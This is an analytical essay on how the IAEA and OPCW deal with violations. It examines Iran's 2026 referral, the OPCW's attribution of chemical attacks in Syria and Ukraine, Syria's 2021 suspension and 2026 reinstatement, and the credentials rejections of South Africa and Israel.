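The Council discussed the case on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the debate but could not veto it because the agenda is a procedural matter, and 11 members voted for it. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi told the Council that, except at the Bushehr power plant, Iran had not given the information and access needed to verify its declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

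Grossi gave the Board much the same account on 18 November. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that the agency was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said he could not report whether Iran was carrying out the Council's and the Board's resolutions. Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Neither the Council nor the Board is known to have adopted new measures against Iran between the referral and late November.

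### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

After the first referral in 2006, Iran argued that the Board had acted illegally because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". The inspectors' reports did avoid the word, and Jenkins notes that ElBaradei insisted on synonyms such as a "breach of the obligation to comply". Goldschmidt replies that these mean the same thing and that the director-general's report on Libya had avoided the word too. The Statute also leaves the finding to the Board, so its validity does not depend on the inspectors' wording. Still, Iran could not have made this argument if the secretariat had been less cautious and used the word.

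In September 2026 Iran, Russia and China said jointly that the new referral "lacks a legal basis". This is hard to reconcile with Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, which obliges the Board to report a breach it has found. Their case against snapback does not apply to the referral, because the Board's duty comes from the Statute, not from Resolution 2231. They would have a stronger argument if they could show that the finding was wrong, but to do that they would have to explain the uranium traces.

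Iran's practical objection is stronger. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, accused the two countries of disrupting inspections and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. Inspectors cannot safely enter a ruined enrichment plant during an air campaign, and the agency had withdrawn its staff for that reason.

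But the fighting does not explain why Iran failed to account for the traces in the years before it began. Nor does it explain the missing information about undamaged facilities, since Iran could report on them without admitting inspectors. The American envoy Jennifer Locetta pointed out that IAEA inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout the war there. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, complained that the Council had stayed silent about the strikes. That is a serious charge against the Council, but it is not a defense against the Board's finding. Whether military action undermines the treaty's own penalties is a separate question.

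### Standing resolutions

Some proposals would have the Security Council decide on consequences before it knows which state will face them. Goldschmidt suggests two binding resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, neither of which would name a country. Each would apply to a state only if the IAEA had found it in non-compliance.

The first resolution would apply to a state that gives notice of leaving the NPT after a finding of non-compliance, as North Korea did in 2003. The notice would automatically count as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender all material and equipment received under its safeguards agreements. The second resolution would require a state that does not fully cooperate after such a finding to suspend uranium enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive work for a time.

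If the Council adopted these resolutions, a majority of the IAEA Board could trigger a binding obligation without another Council vote. A permanent member could no longer protect an ally by vetoing a resolution about it, and any permanent member could veto an attempt to repeal the rule. Under the second resolution, Iran would have had to suspend enrichment after the June 2025 finding if it still did not cooperate.

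The permanent members have one reason to consider this, which is that the rules would not restrict their own weapons programmes. The NPT recognises all five as nuclear-weapon states, and their safeguards agreements are voluntary. But the rules could restrict their allies, and no government knows which of its allies might be affected next. The Council took only a small step towards this in Resolution 1887 of September 2009, when it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay but did not commit itself to any particular consequence.

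Automatic consequences might also make the Board more reluctant to act. It avoided findings against South Korea and Egypt when a finding would have led only to a report to the Council. If every finding could force a country to shut down part of its nuclear industry, hesitant members would have much more reason to abstain or vote no. Goldschmidt's condition that the state must also fail to cooperate reduces this problem, because a state that corrected its mistakes would not have to suspend anything. But someone would have to decide whether the state was cooperating fully. Unless the resolution gave that decision to the IAEA, the dispute would return to the Council, where a permanent member could veto action.

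## Naming the state responsible for a violation

The IAEA seldom has to work out who committed a breach, because a state must account for all the nuclear material on its territory. It can be harder to establish who carried out a chemical attack, since several armed forces may be fighting over the same town and each can blame the others. Unless someone identifies the attacker, a treaty body cannot decide which state has broken the treaty, or whether any state has.

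Attribution identifies who used a banned weapon, but it is not a criminal verdict. A court has the narrower and harder task of deciding whether a particular person is guilty. In remarks published by the OPCW (2023), the coordinator of its attribution team said that the team does not decide individual criminal responsibility or make final findings of non-compliance. Criminal responsibility is a matter for courts, and non-compliance for the OPCW's policy-making organs.

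### Why the fact-finding mission could not name anyone

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria had to "gather facts" about the alleged use of toxic chemicals in the town of Douma and report to the director-general, according to a redacted interim report published by the investigative website Bellingcat (2020). The mission chose sites in consultation with the Syrian government, which was unlikely to welcome a team with orders to name those responsible.

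By the time of the Douma attack on 7 April 2018, Russia's vetoes had ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism, and no international body had a mandate to attribute chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission published interim results in July, and the OPCW (2018) announced that its designated laboratories had found no nerve agents. The final report followed in March 2019. According to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019), the mission had reasonable grounds to conclude that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

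The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* points out that the mission also described details at the scene that independent analysts considered consistent with an attack from the air. Because the Syrian government had aircraft and the armed groups fighting it did not, readers could easily infer that the government was responsible, although the mission had no power to say so.

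### The special session of June 2018

In May 2018 eleven states, including the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Japan, asked for a special session of the OPCW's conference. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 152 states took part in the session on 26 and 27 June. Opponents contested even the agenda, which passed by 98 votes to 9.

Britain proposed a draft decision with the support of 30 other states. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each offered an amendment, but none got more than 23 votes. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24. Under the two-thirds rule, opponents would have needed 42 votes to block it. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, counts 26 abstentions, but counts differ slightly because the official record lists only yes and no votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of one from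 Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft had passed.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate covers attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission finds that use occurred or was likely, and cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had issued no report. Nobody has to vote on whether to open a case. The secretariat reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration", so neither has to approve a conclusion before the secretariat publishes it. The secretariat must also preserve its information and share it with a UN body that the General Assembly created in 2016 to help prosecute crimes in Syria.

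The conference gave the secretariat a much weaker power outside Syria. A state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory can ask the director-general for experts to help identify those responsible. The decision does not let the secretariat open such a case on its own initiative.

### How the team reached its conclusions

The secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Syria refused to cooperate with the team or give it access, although a 2013 Security Council resolution required Syria to do both. The team therefore started from the samples and interviews that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected. It added its own interviews, information from governments, satellite images, analysis of munition fragments and advice from outside forensic experts.

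In the Douma case, the team examined 70 environmental and medical samples and 66 witness statements, modelled how the gas had spread, and simulated the path of the falling cylinders. The OPCW (2023) says several separate analyses support the conclusion, so it does not depend on any single witness or sample.

The team also tests competing explanations, including that the government's opponents staged an attack or that an aircrew acted without orders. The second possibility matters a great deal if the aim is to hold a state responsible. Presenting the first report in 2020, Santiago Oñate, then the team's coordinator, said that attacks of such strategic importance would have required orders from senior Syrian commanders, and that the team had found no other plausible explanation.

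The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe". The International Criminal Court uses the same standard to issue an arrest warrant, but convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team's conclusions are closer to a well-supported charge than to a verdict. This standard is sensible for an organisation whose penalties are modest and reversible, but later decisions can easily omit the qualification. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the decision that suspended Syria's rights, first quotes the "reasonable grounds" and then treats Syria's use of the weapons as established fact. The conference had the authority to make that finding, since judging compliance is its job, but it heard no new evidence to support the greater certainty.

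### The five reports

The team's mandate has produced five reports on attacks in Syria.

| Attack | Report | Named as responsible | Chemical | People harmed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | April 2020 | Syrian air force | Sarin twice, chlorine once | At least 106 affected | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | April 2021 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | 12 affected | 3 years |
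| Douma, 7 April 2018 | January 2023 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | 43 killed, dozens affected | Nearly 5 years |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | February 2024 | Islamic State | Sulfur mustard | 11 affected | Over 8 years |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | January 2026 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | 35 injured, dozens more affected | Over 9 years |

The conclusions are specific enough for a government to check against its own flight records and for prosecutors to use in looking for the commanders. At Ltamenah, Su-22 aircraft of the air force's 50th Brigade took off from Shayrat airbase and dropped sarin bombs at about six in the morning on 24 and 30 March. On 25 March a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital there. In Douma a helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings. The same unit controlled the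 helicopter at Kafr Zeita, where a cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The Marea report is evidence against the charge that the team existed only to accuse the Syrian government, but the delays are harder to defend. All these attacks also took place before the conference created the team, so the reports cannot show whether the prospect of being identified deters anyone.

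Syria began to cooperate after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In June 2025, a new Office of Special Missions in the secretariat took over the mandates of the team and the Fact-Finding Mission. By February 2026, the secretariat had collected over 6,000 documents at Syrian sites and received another 34 boxes from the authorities. Despite this cooperation, when inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

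### The dispute over the Douma evidence

Russia and Syria maintained that opposition groups had staged the Douma attack, and in 2019 they gained support from inside the OPCW. In an internal assessment leaked that May, Ian Henderson, an engineer and OPCW inspector who had gone to Syria, thought it more probable that someone had placed the two cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. A second inspector complained that managers had altered a draft of the interim report. He also argued that the samples contained only traces of chlorine compounds, too little to prove a chlorine attack. Critics of the final report add that toxicologists the mission consulted in 2018 doubted that chlorine could have killed the victims so quickly.

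The OPCW investigated the leak. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, announced that both men had breached confidentiality and that neither had seen all the evidence, because most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. He stood by the mission's conclusion.

The critics have a fair complaint about procedure. The OPCW investigated the leak more visibly than the scientific disagreement behind it. In October 2020, Western members of the Security Council also voted down Russia's attempt to have José Bustani, the former OPCW director-general, speak in support of the dissenters. The mission had noted signs of tampering at the site, so the position of objects in the photographs is weaker evidence than it might seem.

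The 2023 report's findings deserve more weight than the leaked assessment because a different team, with outside experts, re-examined the cylinders and samples, tested the staging theory and found nothing concrete to support it. That team still belonged to the same secretariat, so people who distrust the OPCW will not regard it as an independent check. Courts handle internal disagreement by publishing dissenting opinions alongside the judgment. If the OPCW had done the same in 2019, readers could have compared Henderson's calculations with the organization's response, and the leak would have had much less effect.

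### The legal objection

Russia also denies that the OPCW has any right to attribute attacks. Topky.sk's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019* summarises its position in January 2019: the new mechanism was outside the OPCW's mandate and intruded on the exclusive powers of the Security Council. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Deciding which state carried out an armed attack is a matter of international peace and security, and that belongs to the Security Council.
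2. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW the task of verifying compliance, and nowhere mentions identifying perpetrators.
3. An international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, so the OPCW could acquire this one only by an amendment to the Convention.

The claim about the Security Council is the weakest part. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, but the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that this responsibility is not exclusive. Publishing the name of an attacker neither authorises force nor orders sanctions. The Council can still act on the OPCW's reports, which it can receive through the Secretary-General.

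A more serious point is that the Convention does not mention naming the state responsible. Supporters of the 2018 decision rely on Article VIII, which allows the conference to take decisions on any question related to the Convention and requires it to review compliance. The article also requires the secretariat to carry out verification and report any doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve. The conference can hardly review compliance with the Convention's ban on states using chemical weapons without knowing who used them.

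The best textual support is in the Convention's Verification Annex, which the conference cited in its decision. Inspectors investigating an alleged attack must report any information they find that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision borrowed this language, defining the team's task as reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. An objector can rightly say that reporting such information is different from setting out to identify who was responsible. But the Convention already lets the secretariat address that question to some extent, so the disagreement is about how far it should go.

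If the power to attribute responsibility already existed, no amendment was necessary. Seeking one would also have let either Russia or Syria block attribution on its own, because a formal amendment fails if a single state party votes against it.

However, members must cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions, so when the conference gives the secretariat a new function, it also adds to what every member must do, including those that voted no. If the conference reads its general powers this broadly, it could also take on other tasks that states never expected when they joined. The two-thirds rule limits that risk but does not remove it, since the 2018 decision passed with the votes of only 42% of members. The conference or the Executive Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's permission, but neither has done so. On the text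 alone, the supporters have the better case. States drafting a new treaty could avoid the dispute by expressly granting the power to name the state responsible for a violation.

### The allegations in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids its use as a method of warfare. Ukraine says Russian drones drop tear gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*.

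Ukraine then asked for technical assistance, and the secretariat had samples from the front tested. In November 2024 two designated laboratories confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the village of Illinka. Ukraine dated the attack to 20 September. The OPCW (2025) sent Ukraine a second report in February 2025. It covered three incidents in October 2024, and the laboratories found CS in samples from all three. A third report followed in June.

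None of this established which state was responsible. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the secretariat said its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Chemistry World's headline, *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*, still credits the OPCW with a conclusion about Russia that it had not reached.

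On 17 November 2026, the secretariat published Ukraine's own investigation of the Illinka attack at Ukraine's request. The investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the grenade on a border guards' observation post. They relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, according to Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026). They also traced the grenade's supply route from a Russian state arms manufacturer through a military arsenal to the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 incidents, but their report examines only this one in depth.

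The secretariat had assisted the investigation. It reviewed how the Ukrainians collected samples, handled digital evidence and kept the chain of custody, and found the procedures consistent with its own standards, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). This finding concerns only the investigators' methods, which can be sound even if their conclusion is mistaken. The OPCW has not adopted Ukraine's conclusion as its own.

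At the OPCW's annual conference a few days later, Britain treated the methodology as credible and the conclusions as clear, but still called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* reports that on 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union also called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

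Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations a "smear campaign" and said Russia had itself asked the secretariat for technical assistance in July 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Two days later he dismissed the 79-page Ukrainian report, saying that it rested on a fabricated post from a Telegram channel that no longer exists and that nobody could verify the origin of the report's documents, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*.

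Tarabrin's point about the video deserves an answer because Ukraine is a party to the war and collected the evidence itself. His point does not affect the laboratory results, which show CS in the samples regardless of where the video came from. But the samples came from Ukrainian custody, and the link between the grenade and a Russian unit depends on Ukrainian work. An independent investigation could settle the matter better than either side can, and Russia would have good reason to request one if it were confident that the evidence was fake.

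Ukraine is investigating an attack on its own territory, so under the 2018 decision the OPCW's director-general could lend it experts to identify the perpetrators, though the Ukrainian government would still be in charge of the case. A standing team like the one for Syria would probably need a new decision of the conference, and the votes for that are uncertain. On 24 November Russia received 46 votes in an election for the Executive Council. If all 46 of those states opposed a Ukraine mandate, its sponsors would need 92 votes in favour, ten more than the 2018 decision received. Some of the 46 might well abstain, since a state that supports Russia for a seat may not want to shield it from an investigation. Ukraine's foreign ministry was still calling for stronger investigative mechanisms on 30 November, after the conference had ended.

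### What attribution achieves by itself

Courts can use the evidence behind an attribution, but they cannot simply adopt its conclusion. In 2021 the OPCW's conference urged states to give the greatest possible help to criminal investigations of the attacks attributed to Syria. National prosecutors can also act without the OPCW. On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect and accused him of ordering attacks with at least seven chemical grenades. This is only an accusation, and Ukraine has no obvious way to bring him to trial while he remains in Russia.

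Governments do not need an OPCW attribution to impose sanctions. The United States sanctioned Russian targets over chemical weapons in May 2024 and Britain did so in October, both before the OPCW had confirmed any sample from Ukraine. They relied on their own information. An OPCW attribution would matter more to governments that lack their own intelligence on the war or would not want to act on an American or British accusation alone.

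The damage to a state's reputation is hard to measure. UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 election, Poland won 117 votes, Estonia won 111, and Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row. The OPCW had not attributed any attack in Ukraine to Russia by then, and Russia had begun losing these elections before the first laboratory results. Many governments were probably voting against the invasion as a whole. Syria is a clearer case, because the Ltamenah report named a state from which the Executive Council could demand a remedy, and the Council did so three months later.

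## Suspension of a member's rights

Suspending a member's rights temporarily takes away its vote, its access to office or other privileges. Its obligations continue, so it must still declare its weapons and admit inspectors. In April 2021, the OPCW's conference suspended Syria's rights because Syria had not done what the Executive Council asked of it in July 2020. This was the first time the conference had suspended a member's rights for non-compliance.

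### Expulsion, withdrawal and arrears

Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can expel a member. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, prohibits depriving a state party of its membership, and the IAEA Statute provides only for suspension. This makes sense for arms control, because expelling a violator would probably also end the other members' right to inspect it.

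Member states can choose to withdraw, which is a reason to keep suspensions fairly mild, since a state that gets nothing from membership has less reason to stay. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state party leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but none of them can block its withdrawal. IAEA members can leave by written notice. North Korea did so in June 1994, though the agency maintained that North Korea's safeguards agreement remained in force.

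When a member loses its vote over unpaid contributions, the loss is automatic and ends when the member pays. Suspension for non-compliance always requires other members to judge the state's conduct and to decide when it has improved enough to end the suspension.

### The two suspension clauses

The OPCW and the IAEA can suspend a member's rights only after a recommendation from their governing board and a vote of all members, but their grounds for suspension differ.

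| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII.2 | IAEA Statute, Article XIX.B |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The state misses a deadline to correct a compliance problem | The state has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it |
| Warning | A request from the Executive Council, with a deadline | None in the clause itself |
| Recommendation | Executive Council, by 28 of 41 votes | Board of Governors, normally by a simple majority of votes cast |
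| Decision | Conference, by consensus or two thirds of votes cast | General Conference, by two thirds of votes cast |
| Penalty | Rights and privileges restricted or suspended | Privileges and rights of membership suspended |
| End | When the state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform | Not specified |

Under Article XII.2, members can suspend a state's rights if it has been asked to correct a situation "raising problems with regard to its compliance" and has missed the deadline. They do not have to prove a breach, so a government gains nothing by refusing to answer questions. The danger is that a majority could set demands that no government could meet and then punish the failure. The Executive Council's high voting threshold is the main protection against this.

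The IAEA's test is harder to apply. The IAEA Statute does not specify how many violations count as "persistent" or how long they must last, and a single grave breach might not qualify. Article XII.C requires the Board to call on a state to remedy non-compliance, but Article XIX.B does not make a deadline a condition of suspension. It also does not specify how a suspended member regains its rights.

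The General Conference has never suspended a member under this clause. Iran is an obvious candidate, since the Board's June 2025 finding covered failures going back to 2019. The Board could recommend suspension with the same votes that carried the September 2026 referral. Suspension would then need two thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference, which, by Iran's account, elected Iran to one of its committees that same month.

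### From the Council's demands to the suspension

The Executive Council acted on the report that blamed Syria's air force for the three attacks on Ltamenah. OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) lists the measures that Syria had to complete within 90 days:

1. Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
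2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and its production facilities.
3. Resolve every outstanding issue about its initial declaration, the account of its weapons programme that it gave after joining the Convention in 2013.

The third demand was the largest, because inspectors had 19 unresolved issues with that declaration, according to Quinn and Masterson. The director-general, Fernando Arias, wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to offer the secretariat's help. He had received no reply by 14 October, when he reported that Syria had completed none of the measures.

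The Executive Council's July decision had already recommended that the conference act under Article XII if Arias reported that Syria had failed to comply, so the Council did not have to vote again after the deadline. This was shrewd because the July decision had passed with only one vote to spare, and a second vote would have given hesitant members another chance to let the case drop. It was also fair to Syria, which knew in July what would follow if it ignored the demands.

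The conference voted to suspend Syria on 21 April 2021, with well over the required two-thirds majority. Joanna Roper, the British ambassador to the OPCW, called the decision "a measured response". Rania Alrifaiy, Syria's delegate, had urged members to reject what she called fabricated allegations.

### What Syria lost and what it still owed

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could no longer vote in the conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either organ or their subsidiary bodies. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Because members had suspended only the listed rights, Syria also kept others, such as the right to request a challenge inspection.

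Syria still had to meet all its obligations, including declaring and destroying its weapons, admitting inspectors and refraining from chemical attacks. The conference repeated the Council's three demands and also demanded that Syria cooperate with the attribution team, which it had so far refused to do.

This was a light penalty for a government accused of gassing its own citizens. Syria lost one vote among 193 and the chance to compete for one of the Asian group's few Council seats. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as "largely symbolic", but also as a political signal that members would not accept such breaches. The ban on holding office had some practical value, since it kept Syria from chairing meetings about its own case.

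The conference also agreed to reinstate Syria's rights once the director-general reported that it had met all three demands. He would report on them regularly. Syria could therefore see exactly what it had to do, but the decision would not restore any rights for meeting only some of the demands.

### How Syria regained its rights

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The Executive Council held an extraordinary meeting four days later, where Arias reminded members that Syria had still not declared its full programme, according to the OPCW (2024). A state remains the same state in international law when its government changes, so the new authorities inherited Syria's obligations and its suspension.

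Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and Syria's new leaders promised him full cooperation. On 5 March the caretaker foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, repeated the promise in person to the Executive Council in The Hague (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors began visiting sites that month. By May 2026 they had been to more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts.

In October 2025 the Executive Council adopted a decision submitted by Qatar on destroying leftover chemical weapons, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2025). In it, the Council encouraged the conference to revisit the suspension if Syria kept making progress. The Council also renamed its standing agenda item on the Syrian programme to refer to "Assad-era" remnants, which separated the new government from the old one's conduct.

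On 28 November the conference authorised the Council to decide on reinstatement, "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Under its terms, the decision responds to Syria's specific circumstances and creates no precedent. Article VIII of the Convention allows the conference to delegate functions to the Council. Delegating also saved time, because the Council meets several times a year and the conference normally only once.

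In a report dated 24 May 2026, the director-general wrote that Syria had not completed any of the three measures set as conditions in 2021. Inspectors had resolved 7 of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme.

But the same OPCW report describes cooperation that Assad's government had never offered. With the Syrian authorities' support, inspectors had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites, according to Abdulghany. Nineteen issues were still open on 29 June.

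The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar submitted the draft decision and another 66 states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Council adopted it by consensus. The members cited "a significant change in circumstances", according to *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Reuters, 2026). On the same day, the Council approved a plan to verify the destruction of some weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements for inspecting storage sites there and in Homs.

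### Whether members should have changed the conditions

The case against the change is that Syria got its vote back without meeting any of the conditions members set in 2021. "Any progress made" is a very weak standard because almost any government could show some progress. The clause about precedent may stop another state from citing the Syrian case as a legal precedent, but that state could still expect similar treatment. If suspended governments think they can negotiate the conditions later, they have less reason to meet them now. Members also gave up some leverage while most questions about Syria's declaration were still unresolved.

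The change was still sensible. The Executive Council had written its demands for a government that knew what it was hiding and could have declared it within 90 days. The new authorities had to search for weapons their predecessors had concealed, often with incomplete records and few experts. They could open a site to inspectors immediately, but they could not promise to resolve every old discrepancy.

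Completion also depended on funding from other states. Abdulghany reports that the secretariat estimated it would need a further €12.3 million for its work in Syria in 2027. The OPCW then paused deployments to Syria from December 2026 because of its funding crisis. Under the original condition, Syria would have stayed without a vote partly because other governments had not paid their dues.

Article XII of the Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a suspension to last until the state "undertakes the necessary action to conform with its obligations". That could mean either starting the work or finishing it. The conference chose the stricter meaning in 2021, when it required Syria to complete every measure. In 2025 it moved towards the looser one, which fits better with the Convention's basic approach, as UNIDIR describes it, of bringing states back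 into compliance.

The conference had to agree to delegate the decision to the Council, which then had to agree to reinstate Syria. The director-general's report, available before the Council decided, recorded the unmet demands. Members did not have to claim that Syria had complied in order to restore its vote, so their political choice did not compromise the inspectors' assessment.

The fault lay mainly in the 2021 decision, which allowed Syria to regain its three rights only all together. Members could have restored them in stages, for example by returning Syria's vote when it gave inspectors full access, and its rights to hold office and stand for the Council when the secretariat accepted its declaration. Article XII would have permitted this, because it lets the conference restrict rights as well as suspend them. A staged plan would have rewarded cooperation early and still left Syria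 an incentive to resolve the problems with its declaration, which would take longer.

A suspension could also expire after a fixed time unless members renew it. This would force them to review old penalties, but it would also let a third of the voters end a suspension by blocking renewal while the state was still in breach. Setting conditions for lifting the suspension is safer, provided that a cooperative government can meet at least some of them quickly.

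### Whether the suspension changed Syria's conduct

Assad's government completed none of the measures between April 2021 and its fall more than three and a half years later. Inspectors had 19 unresolved issues with Syria's declaration in 2020 and 19 in May 2026, although new issues may have replaced some old ones. In its October 2025 decision, the Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government, which includes all of the suspension under Assad. By November 2023, when the conference recommended export measures, members had concluded that they needed more pressure.

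The suspension cannot be credited with ending chemical attacks either. The attacks that the OPCW has attributed to Syria date from 2018 or earlier, so the suspension did not interrupt a series of attributed attacks. It might have discouraged new ones, but the course of the war could equally explain their absence.

Syria's cooperation does not show that the suspension worked, because it began after rebels overthrew the government that had incurred the penalty. The new leaders may have wanted their OPCW rights back, but they had much larger reasons to cooperate. They were trying to repair relations with the West, and one day before the OPCW restored Syria's vote, the United States announced that it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Newsday (2026). They also had an interest in finding dangerous weapons on their own territory before somebody else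 did.

FDD's *Two Years On, Syria’s Suspension from the OPCW Was Beneficial* (2023) argues that the suspension was worthwhile because it held Syria to account, and urges members to suspend Russia next. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to mark a breach and deny the offender a say in the organisation, but it is not evidence that a suspended government will disarm. One case with so light a penalty also does not show that suspension never works.

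Syria stayed in the Convention. Leaving would have gained Syria little, because a 2013 Security Council resolution separately required it to give up its chemical weapons. Because it was still a member, inspectors could start work in 2025 under existing obligations, without waiting for the new government to join a treaty. Expelling Syria, which the Convention did not allow, would have made that harder.

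### South Africa, Israel and the use of credentials

The IAEA's record shows how members can get around a suspension clause to punish a state for political reasons. The first target was South Africa, which had held a seat on the Board as Africa's most advanced nuclear state. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, although South Africa still had the continent's most developed nuclear industry, was a major uranium producer, and clearly met the Statute's technical test. Most members objected to apartheid and suspected that South Africa was building a bomb.

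In 1979 the General Conference went further and rejected the South African delegation's credentials, the documents in which a government names its delegates. A conference normally checks credentials only to confirm that the delegates are the people their government named. The rejection shut South Africa out of the session without a recommendation from the Board, proof of persistent violations or a two-thirds vote. South Africa did not return to the General Conference until 1994.

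The method of rejecting a delegation's credentials had come from the United Nations. In October 1974 France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed a proposal in the Security Council to expel South Africa. The General Assembly had already rejected the South African delegation's credentials, and two weeks after the veto it barred the delegation from the rest of the session. Rejecting credentials can therefore get around the veto, but it also lets a majority remove a member without meeting the conditions for removal in the organisation's founding treaty.

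Members were right to suspect South Africa, which later admitted building six nuclear weapons. But it had not yet joined the NPT, and its unsafeguarded enrichment plant broke no agreement with the IAEA. Exclusion did not stop the weapons programme, which produced most of its bombs while South Africa was absent from the conference.

The threat of formal suspension may have had slightly more effect. In June 1987 the Board recommended that the General Conference suspend South Africa under Article XIX.B. As the conference opened that September, President P.W. Botha announced that his government was willing to discuss joining the NPT, and members postponed the vote. But the offer committed him to very little. South Africa joined only in 1991, after the Cold War and the conflict in Angola had wound down and a new president had ordered the bombs dismantled.

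In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, so members had good reason to see the strike as an attack on the agency's work. But Article XIX.B concerns violations of the Statute and of agreements made under it, and neither expressly covers bombing another state's reactor. In September 1982 a proposal to suspend Israel failed to win two thirds of the votes in the General Conference.

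Israel's opponents then challenged its delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority, and won 41 to 39. Under the two-thirds rule, they would have needed 54 of those 80 votes. The decision came near the end of the session and had little effect on Israel, but it harmed the agency more because the United States walked out, withheld money and stayed away until the following year, when the IAEA confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

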